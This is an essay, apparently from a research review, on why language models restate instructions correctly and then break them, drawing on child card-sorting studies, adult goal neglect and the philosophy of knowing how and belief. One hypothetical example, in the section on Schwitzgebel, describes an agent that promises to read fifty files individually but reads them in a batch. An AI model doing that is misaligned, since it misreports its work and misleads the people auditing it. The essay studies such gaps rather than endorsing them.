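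Neither Stroop tasks nor semantic illusions match the most puzzling cases, in which a model states the instruction correctly and then breaks it. For example, Hermes-4 wrote that every answer should be "USA" and then answered "EU". People in a Stroop task rarely say the written word instead of the ink color, and people who fall for the Moses question haven't noticed that it names the wrong person. Children who state a new card-sorting rule and then sort by the old one are a closer match.

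## What do children and brain-injured patients who state a rule and break it show?

Alexander Luria, a Soviet neuropsychologist, asked patients with frontal lobe damage to raise a hand when a light came on. When it did, a patient might say "I must raise my hand!" but not try to raise it. Baddeley and Duncan, in *The central executive component of working memory*, retell this case and describe another patient, who was given scissors and string and told not to cut yet. He started cutting at once. When someone pointed this out, he kept cutting and said, "Yes, I know I'm not to cut it."

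Like Hermes-4, these patients stated the rule at about the moment they broke it. But such episodes were rare and unpredictable, so psychologists needed tasks that produced them regularly. One task does this in three-year-olds and another in ordinary adults.

### Where does the blue truck go?

Philip Zelazo, Douglas Frye and Tanja Rapus reported in 1996 on children who state a rule and break it, using the dimensional change card sort. An experimenter lays out two target cards, for example a blue flower and a red truck. Each card the child sorts matches one target in colour and the other in shape. A blue truck goes with the flower in the colour game and with the red truck in the shape game.

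Three-year-olds make almost no mistakes in the first game, whichever one it is. When the experimenter then tells them to play the other game and explains its rules, most keep playing the first. Blackwell, Cepeda and Munakata (2009) describe a child who, after being told to switch to the shape game, correctly points to the red truck when asked about trucks but then puts a blue truck with the blue flower. By the age of four or five, most children can switch.

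Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the experimenter goes over the new rules repeatedly. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Sticking to the Rules*, Zelazo's explanation is that three-year-olds can form a rule for each game but not a higher rule for choosing between them, such as "if this is the colour game, look at the colour, and if it is the shape game, look at the shape". *The development of executive function in early childhood* (Zelazo, Muller and colleagues, 2003) tested this theory in nine experiments. The theory treats the error as a form of inability, since the child knows both rules but can't select between them.

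### Was the question easier than the sorting?

Yuko Munakata and Benjamin Yerys objected in 2001 that answering the question was easier than sorting. "Where do the trucks go in the shape game?" mentions only a shape, so nothing in it suggests the old answer. The blue truck that the child has to sort also has a colour, which suggests the old answer, the flower.

They therefore also asked questions that contained the conflict, such as where the *blue* trucks go in the shape game. Children did much worse on these than on the simple questions, and the gap between what they said and how they sorted largely disappeared.

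On this account, a child uses a single store of knowledge for both talking and acting, and the new rule can be in it at different strengths. Suppose the new rule gives the red truck 3 units of support, while the habit from the first game gives the blue flower 5 units whenever something blue is involved. The simple question doesn't involve blue, so the red truck has 3 units to the flower's 0 and the child answers correctly. When the child has to sort a blue truck or answer a question about blue trucks, the flower has 5 units to the red truck's 3, so the habit overrides the rule and the child gets both wrong.

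The matched questions don't rule out Zelazo's theory, though, because both theories predict that children will fail the harder question. Zelazo's theory predicts this because a child who has no higher rule for choosing between the games should also be unable to say where blue trucks go in one of them.

Response times offer a better test. If a weak new rule causes the sorting errors, children who make them should also be slower to answer simple questions, even when they answer correctly. Nicholas Cepeda and Munakata found this pattern in 2007. Older children also give reason to favour graded strength. Blackwell and colleagues mention six-year-olds who first judged whether a speaker was happy or sad from the words, then had to judge from the tone of voice. Many kept using the words, although they could answer questions about the new rule. Choosing between words and tone takes the same kind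 of higher rule as choosing between colour and shape, which most six-year-olds can do. But children have been listening to what people say for much longer than they have been sorting the cards, and the strength of that habit would explain why this failure continues to a later age.

Children also do better when the card shows colour and shape separately, for example as an uncoloured truck next to a patch of blue. They still have to choose between the same two rules, so a complete inability to choose can't explain why they fail with ordinary cards.

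Some evidence suggests a gap that Munakata and Yerys's objection doesn't cover. In *Age-related asynchrony of knowledge and action*, children a little under three sorted things into categories such as objects found inside or outside a house. They did better on a test of whether they knew the categories than on the sorting. They had not first learned an opposite rule, so a leftover habit can't explain the difference. Helping them remember the task didn't improve their sorting either. By 36 months, children did equally well on both tests. The knowledge test may still have been easier in some other way, and each group in the memory experiment had only 12 children.

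Munakata and Yerys's objection also applies when a check of a language model's knowledge leaves out the familiar answer. A matched check would include that answer, for example by asking whether someone who proposed seven crossings for the altered goat puzzle was right. If the model also failed this check, the apparent gap between knowing and doing would shrink, but the model could still have encoded the size of the boat.

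### A plus sign that people ignore

In *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) named the adult version of this failure "goal neglect". A person understands and remembers a requirement but disregards it, as though it had slipped their mind. Duncan and colleagues found it in patients with frontal lobe damage and in some healthy people.

Baddeley and Duncan's earlier report on the same line of research describes the task. Thirteen pairs of letters or numbers flash up side by side, one pair every 0.4 seconds. At the start, an on-screen instruction gives the side to watch, left or right, and the participant reads aloud the letters on that side. After the tenth pair, a plus or minus sign appears. A plus means the participant should watch the right for the rest of the trial, and a minus means the left. The sign requires a change of side on half of the trials.

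Of 90 adults aged 29 to 47, 15 ignored the sign throughout the first block of 12 trials. Fourteen of them stayed on the side where they had started. Nobody had this kind of trouble with the other requirements, which were to read out only letters and to begin on the correct side.

The researchers checked that participants understood the rule. After a practice trial, they asked each participant what to do on seeing a plus or a minus, and they repeated the rule and the practice until the participant answered correctly. They left a sheet of paper marked PLUS on the right of the table and one marked MINUS on the left. At the end of the block they asked for the rule again, and all 90 participants stated it correctly.

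Five of seven patients with damage mainly to the frontal lobes also failed the first block, a much higher rate than 15 in 90, even allowing for the small number of patients. Among healthy people, those who scored low on a test of solving unfamiliar problems failed most often. The correlation was 0.38 in the first group and above 0.5 in two later ones, so the test was far from a perfect predictor.

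### What reminders and corrections changed

If people ignored the sign because they couldn't switch sides quickly enough, reminding them of the rule shouldn't have helped. After the first block, everyone in the first group repeated the rule. Half also answered questions after each trial about which sign they had seen, which side they had watched and whether they had been right. A second group, aged 60 to 70, got either these questions or large arrows pointing at the sign. The researchers later pointed out each mistake to the second group and asked them to correct it. A third group also had to press keys when dots appeared, and got corrections straight after the first block.

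The pass rates that Baddeley and Duncan report correspond to these numbers of people:

| Group | Failed the first block | Still failing after reminders or arrows | Still failing after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 adults aged 29 to 47 | 15 | 8 | no corrections given |
| 41 adults aged 60 to 70 | 17 | 11 | 0 |
| 38 adults aged 40 to 50, with dots | 8 | no separate reminders | 0 |

Everyone who received corrections eventually used the sign properly, so inability can't explain their earlier failures. The effect of the milder reminders is less clear. In the first group, only one of the 16 people who had failed the first eight trials passed the next four. After the reminder, 6 of the remaining 15 passed within four trials. In the older group, the improvement after the reminders or arrows was not statistically significant.

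Asking participants about the rule also reminded them of it, and some improved after only stating it. A correct answer at the end of the block therefore doesn't show that they had the rule in mind while the letters were appearing. A model's correct answer to a separate query is limited in much the same way. Participants felt that the requirement had slipped their mind, which suggests that they often weren't thinking of it during the task.

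That makes goal neglect look more like disconnection than override. But the researchers scored which letters people read out, and that score would not show whether a sign made someone hesitate before staying on the same side. Disconnection explains the patient with the scissors less well, because he was talking about the rule as he cut.

### More rules, more neglect

The number of instructions matters as well as the strength of the old habit. *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) describes a 2008 experiment in which people responded to pairs of numbers inside coloured shapes. One group also learned and practised what to do with numbers without shapes around them. The researchers then told this group, correctly, that no such numbers would appear in the main trials. The group still neglected the rules for the shapes more often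 than people who had never heard the extra instructions.

Bhandari and Duncan's experiments suggest that extra rules increase neglect only if they belong to the same part of the task as the neglected rule. In a task with two separate parts, complicating one did not increase neglect in the other. The neglect also took hold over the first few trials, as people turned the instructions into a way of doing the task. Biondo (2018), in *Characterising goal neglect by investigating the effects of complexity and task structure*, also links early errors to how people set up the task, but attributes later ones more to a failure to keep watching for the signal.

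Jo's finding that the STAR instruction mostly failed inside a much longer prompt may parallel the human result. The human experiment is better controlled because its extra rules never applied during the main trials, whereas some of the extra lines in Jo's prompt did apply to the model's answer.

### Card sorting without a stated rule

Tests of language models have mostly used a different card task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. Participants match cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies. They have to work it out from feedback on whether each match was right, and after a while the rule changes without notice.

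De Langis and colleagues tested six open models without a chain of thought on a text version of the test. The models got between 27% and 44% of the matches right, while people typically get 70% to 80%. A model that followed one rule throughout would have been right about a third of the time. In five of the six models, matches that followed the previous rule outnumbered all other errors. Accuracy also fell as the conversation grew longer.

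Models score much higher when they reason before answering. Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, counted how many times a participant completed ten correct matches in a row, after which the rule changed. With text input, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.5 when it answered directly and 5.0 when it reasoned first. GPT-4o went from 0.3 to 4.6 and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 0.4 to 4.8, while 30 people averaged 4.7. A version about alien planetary systems gave similar results, so the models were probably not just repeating what they had read about the famous test.

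Newer models also do well at card sorting. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave three tests to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, and found that the models did best on card sorting. With text input, the best models matched or exceeded a small group of humans.

None of this directly measures whether a model follows an instruction it has understood. A model that matches by the wrong rule may not have worked out the right one. Some errors with the old rule are necessary, because a participant usually discovers an unannounced change by applying the old rule and being told it is wrong. Claude made 6.3 such errors per test with its chain of thought, and each test required it to discover at least four changes.

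The results closest to a knowing-doing gap come from the weaker models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested on images. Most of these models' errors came after they had found the right rule, which the researchers inferred from three correct matches in a row. But a model could make three correct matches by luck, and misreading the next picture would also look like abandoning the rule. A test closer to the children's would state the new rule before each card and ask the model about it. Camassa and Shiller's conversations partly resemble this test because a stated instruction competed with a run of contrary answers, but the instruction came before the habit instead of after it.

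### Differences in development, memory and fatigue

The children formed their habit only minutes earlier, from a handful of cards, whereas a model's default answer to a famous puzzle comes from training on a great deal of text. Children also outgrow the failure. A model's weights stay the same until developers retrain it, and the next version doesn't necessarily do better, as DeepSeek's scores on impossible requests showed.

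Memory also works differently in models and people. The adults in the letter task had to remember what the signs meant, with only two sheets of paper to help. A model's instruction normally stays in its context word for word, so a model that doesn't follow it hasn't forgotten it in the human sense. Haznitrama and colleagues gave their models the full history of each card test, which removed most of the need for memory. When people also got the history, their average score rose from 0.78 to 0.84, so some human errors on the test come from forgetting.

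People also tire or lose concentration. In a game where children must tap once when the experimenter taps twice, and twice when the experimenter taps once, younger children started well but got worse over only 16 trials. A model does not tire, so the falling accuracy that de Langis and colleagues saw must have another cause, perhaps the growing number of earlier cards and wrong answers in the context.

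After a child sorts a card, psychologists can't return the child to the moment before and ask a question instead, so they can't compare what the child would say and do from exactly the same state. Researchers can make that comparison with a language model by copying the context, then asking the question in one copy and giving the task in the other.

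## What would count as understanding an instruction one does not follow?

Suppose a model receives the goat puzzle in two copies of the same context. In one, it correctly answers a question about the boat, but in the other, it answers the puzzle itself with "seven". Whether the model understood the sentence about the boat depends partly on what understanding requires, which running the model again can't show. Philosophers argued about this long before language models existed, mostly using examples of people who know a rule but don't act on it.

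### Reciting a rule and being able to use it

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Gilbert Ryle (1946) imagines a weak chess player whose opponent tells him every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The player memorizes them all and recites them on demand, but still plays badly. Ryle concludes that knowing how to do something is not a matter of knowing more facts.

Ryle argues that even if the right maxim came to mind during the game, the player might not see that it applied, or how to apply it. This is his answer to the objection that the player doesn't really know the maxims, or doesn't think of them at the right moment. Gemma2 27B did something similar in the button-pressing game when it wrote that the untried buttons had infinite values and then chose green again.

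Ryle also argues more generally that acting intelligently cannot always mean considering a rule first and then following it. If it did, nobody could ever start, because people can consider a rule well or badly, and considering it intelligently would require first considering another rule, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, philosophers still disagree about how to reconstruct this argument. One objection is that people can use a fact without first considering it, as when someone who knows that a door handle turns simply turns it.

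Even if the argument fails, it draws attention to the step from stating a rule to applying it, which is easy to overlook. Ryle describes a pupil who understands an argument's premises and conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds another premise, that if the original premises are true, so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this too and still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. A chain of thought can fail in the same way. Every sentence the model writes about the rule goes into the context, but the model still has to get from those sentences to the answer.

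For Ryle, people show that they know a rule by following it, so a correct restatement is at most part of understanding. He distinguishes "museum-possession" of knowledge from "workshop-possession". Someone who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley, but can't use it to work out the distance to a village on the way, has only museum-possession of it. Under the shallow restatement explanation, a model would be in the same position, able to paraphrase the sentence about the roomy boat but unable to work out anything from it.

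Ryle adds that people can learn facts by being told, but learn methods only through practice and examples. GPT-4's results in base 9 fit this, since naming the base was often not enough but worked examples helped a great deal.

Ryle's account is less helpful when following an instruction takes no skill. Answering "USA" to every question is easy, unlike playing chess, and Hermes-4 still answered "EU". Ryle gives a similar example himself, saying that he often fills and lights his pipe while persuading himself to smoke less. He obviously knows how to put a pipe down, and lighting it doesn't show that he misunderstood his own argument.

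### Could knowing how be a kind of knowing that?

In *Knowing How*, Stanley and Williamson (2001) reject Ryle's distinction and argue that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, a position philosophers call intellectualism. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* quotes their analysis, on which the claim that Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle is true if there is some way w such that she knows that w is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and she thinks of w under a "practical mode of presentation".

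A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. Hannah might think of riding a bicycle as the method on page 12 of a manual, or in the way a cyclist does when setting off. Both thoughts can be about the same method, but only the second way of thinking guides her movements.

On this view, a model that restates an instruction but breaks it may know what the instruction requires and lack only the practical way of thinking about it. A correct restatement is then better evidence of understanding than it is on Ryle's view, because the model restates the same fact it would use to follow the instruction.

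Intellectualists also commonly hold that a person can know how to do something without being able to do it, as a ski instructor might teach a stunt she can't perform. This view would fit the cases in which GPT-4 turned a cake upside down as instructed but drew it badly, since one could say that the model knew how to follow the instruction but lacked the ability.

Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, objects that a person can know that a certain way of moving is a way to swim without knowing how to swim. An intellectualist can answer that this person doesn't think of the movements in the practical way, but Glick argues that this answer doesn't adequately solve the problem.

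The answer is especially weak for a language model if the only sign that the model lacked the practical mode is that it broke the instruction, because citing the missing mode then only restates the failure. It would explain the failure only if researchers could identify the practical mode independently, for example as internal activity that changes the model's output when they copy it into another run.

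### When is a failure only one of performance?

The linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance is another way to credit someone with knowledge they fail to show. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when it uses that knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who knows the past tense of "swim" but accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday". An English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the knowledge.

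The terms can cause confusion, because Zhang's title *Comprehension Without Competence* uses "competence" for reliable execution, which is closer to what Chomsky calls performance.

Firestone argues that researchers should allow for a gap between knowledge and performance in machines, as psychologists do in infants. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, even if they know something about gravity. When psychologists show them puppet shows, they stare longer at objects that float without support. Dropping toys can be called a failure of performance because poor hand control could explain it and the knowledge appears in a test that doesn't require using the hands.

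Most of Firestone's examples come from image classifiers, which have to choose from a fixed list of labels. That makes it seem less absurd that some of them confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, people agreed with the classifiers more often than chance. Models had to give each impossible engineering design a single label, which raised a similar doubt about what their answers show.

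Sometimes none of the likely constraints on performance explains a failure. In one study, nine image classifiers learned to judge whether two shapes were touching or whether one enclosed the other, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best classifier did no better than chance after a million. Firestone notes that people and classifiers chose between the same two labels, that poor eyesight couldn't explain why people did better, and that the pictures weren't designed to suit people. He concludes that the classifiers probably lack the ability to judge sameness, though he grants that another test might still reveal it.

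By this standard, some language model failures look like failures of performance, such as the errors that models corrected once Tsui added "Wait". Success after retraining is different, because retraining changes the model's weights. Firestone describes classifiers that went by an object's texture until researchers trained them on images where only shape was informative, and he takes this to show that they could have used shape all along. It shows that classifiers of that design could learn to use shape, but the original ones may not have been able to use it.

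The distinction becomes an excuse when any failure can be blamed on some constraint, such as the wording, the length of the prompt or the token limit. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel discusses the same problem for claims about what people believe and suggests, as a rough rule, rejecting an excuse if accepting it would make the claim useless. For example, someone might claim that a model understands changed conditions except when a familiar answer competes with them. An altered version of a famous puzzle always has a familiar answer, so no failure on such puzzles could count against the claim. Researchers can guard against this by naming in advance both the constraint and the change that should make the failure disappear.

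Knowledge is harder to separate from performance in a language model than in a human speaker. A speaker's knowledge of grammar is plausibly separate from the limits of their memory, but a model's tendency to give the familiar answer is in the same weights that let it restate the instruction. Treating that tendency as only a limit on performance assumes that the restatement reflects what the model knows. One could equally take the familiar answer as what it knows and the restatement as copying.

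Researchers also risk holding models to a standard that people don't meet. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence. Duncan and colleagues did not conclude that the adults who ignored the sign in the letter task had failed to understand the rule.

### Available for one purpose and not for another

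People who know how to spell "dreamt" may still get stuck when asked for an English word that ends in "mt", and then recognize the word at once when someone gives it. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, use this example to argue that information can be available to a person for one purpose and not for another.

Another of their examples is Jack, who can give his neighbour's apartment number when he hears her name but can't produce her name from the number. If we say that Jack believes Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, we wrongly predict that he can answer both questions. If we say that he doesn't, we wrongly predict that he can answer neither. Elga and Rayo therefore describe a person's state of mind with an "access table", which lists the information available in each kind of situation. A table for a model that fails the goat puzzle might look like this:

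| What the user asks | Information available for the reply |
|---|---|
| How many can the boat hold? | The boat holds the man and the goat together |
| Could the man and the goat cross in one trip? | The boat holds the man and the goat together |
| How many crossings does the farmer need? | Nothing about the size of the boat |

Whether this model understood the sentence about the boat depends on the task, just as whether a phone book is easy to search depends on whether one has a name or a number. It understood the sentence for describing the boat, but not for counting crossings.

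Calling the model "confused" about the boat would lose this detail. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who picks bearded men out of police line-ups but helps an artist draw a beardless man, and another who does the reverse. Both are confused about the beard, but they behave differently. Language models also show opposite patterns. ChatGPT rejected its own correct answer to 7 + 8, while the code models followed diagnoses that they rejected when asked.

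The approach also makes the dispute about knowing how less important. To turn right, a cyclist typically starts by steering left, but most cyclists would say that they start by steering right. Elga and Rayo suggest that knowing how and knowing that may differ only in which actions the information is available for. Stanley and Williamson could accept this, since a practical mode of presentation might amount to having the information available for acting.

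Access tables don't show when the information became available. Elga and Rayo compare this to ordering a book, where a buyer who wants it quickly may not care whether the shop has it in stock or prints it on demand. Researchers who rely on a separate query do need to know whether the information was available before the query.

It is also unclear how many rows a table should have. Llama-3.2-3B counted ten apples correctly when commas separated the words but not when spaces did. A table with a row for every wording and format would fit all the results without explaining them. Elga and Rayo want rows narrow enough to capture the behaviour but broad enough to describe it systematically. For language models, a row such as "questions with a famous answer" is useful if it predicts failures on untried puzzles.

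### Between believing and not believing

Schwitzgebel describes Ben, who reads an email saying the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. He still drives towards the bridge on each of the next two mornings. Does he believe the bridge is closed?

According to Schwitzgebel, neither "yes" nor "no" is quite the right answer to whether Ben believes the bridge is closed. He treats a belief as a cluster of dispositions, including what a person would say, do, feel and infer. Ben has some of the dispositions that go with this belief and lacks others. Schwitzgebel compares this to a computer that is stable except after a print job. One can list when it crashes, but there's no good answer to whether it is simply stable.

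An instruction is neither true nor false, so strictly speaking nobody believes one. But we can still ask whether Hermes-4 believed that the user wanted "USA" every time. Schwitzgebel's approach would be to describe what the model wrote without insisting on a yes or no answer.

A simple answer can still be enough for a particular purpose. Another of Schwitzgebel's examples is Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but keeps expecting less of her Black students. Someone who wants to know which side she would take in a debate can say that she believes in equality. A Black student deciding whether to take her class has good reason to say that Juliet doesn't. Likewise, suppose an agent promises to read fifty files one by one and then reads them in a batch. An auditor who needs them read individually could reasonably say that the agent hasn't taken in the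 instruction. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* defends this kind of demanding standard because it directs attention to how someone acts overall.

Schwitzgebel's view also suggests wider knowledge checks, because a restatement tests only one of the many dispositions that would go with understanding. Ben, for example, forgets to allow extra time for the journey and doesn't notice that his new route passes the dry cleaner's. Researchers could look for similar lapses in a model by asking how long the farmer's trip takes or whether the goat ever waits alone.

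The view doesn't explain why someone has some of the relevant dispositions but not others. Ben forgets about the bridge while driving, whereas Ryle lights his pipe while agreeing that he shouldn't. Both might count as in-between cases, although their causes seem different.

In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2008) describes leaving her wallet at home before a trip and borrowing cash from a friend. While telling him that she didn't have her wallet, she searched her bag for it so that she could put the cash away. Gendler argues that she still believed the wallet was at home. She wasn't deceiving herself or in doubt about where it was, and she hadn't forgotten, since she was thinking about its absence at that moment. She attributes the search to an "alief", an automatic pattern of perception, feeling and action that getting hold of the cash had set off.

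This is closer to Hermes-4's failure than Ben's drive is, because the correct statement came just before the wrong action. If Gendler's account applies, the model fully understood the instruction and something like a habit produced "EU".

Schwitzgebel objects that judgement and habit are not so separate. His habit of walking to his old parking place can change as soon as he starts parking somewhere new, while people often keep their considered judgements despite contrary evidence. The objection is even stronger for a language model, which produces both its restatement and its wrong answer by predicting tokens. The "EU" habit also came from earlier turns in the same conversation, and a model could treat those turns as evidence that the user now wanted "EU". Gendler's aliefs also typically involve feelings such as fear or disgust, which have no established counterpart in a language model.

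### Which views leave something for experiments to decide?

If Gendler is right, whether the instruction was overridden or disconnected is a factual question, because the belief is present and one can ask what effect it had while the habit took over. In another of her examples, visitors to a glass walkway above the Grand Canyon believe that it is safe and step onto it, but hesitantly, so the belief and the alief both affect what they do. The wallet story doesn't show whether her belief slowed the search at all. An alief is therefore compatible with either explanation.

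The question is also factual for anyone who calls the failure one of performance. They accept that the model has the relevant knowledge, so they can ask whether that knowledge affected the answer but was too weak to make the model follow the instruction, or had no effect.

Ryle would object to the disconnection account's description of the failure as understanding that never reached the answer, because it treats understanding as an inner event that something must then carry over into action. He argued that any such go-between would have to both grasp the rule and act on it, which is the combination it was supposed to explain. He would say that a model that never uses a rule understands it less. But the claim that later layers don't use information present in an earlier layer makes sense whether or not anyone calls that information understanding.

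On Schwitzgebel's view and on Elga and Rayo's, we no longer need to ask whether the model really understood, but the causal question remains open. Suppose two models both answer "seven". Adding the sentence about the roomy boat makes "one" more likely in the first model and changes nothing in the second. Schwitzgebel can count this as a difference in their dispositions. A simple access table would miss it, since the information fails to produce the right answer in either model. Elga and Rayo prefer tables with degrees of belief, which might capture it, although the probability a model gives to an answer is not necessarily a degree of belief.

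These philosophers could all agree that the sentence changed one model's probabilities and not the other's, and by how much, but still disagree about whether a rise from 0.02 to 0.04, say, would show any understanding.
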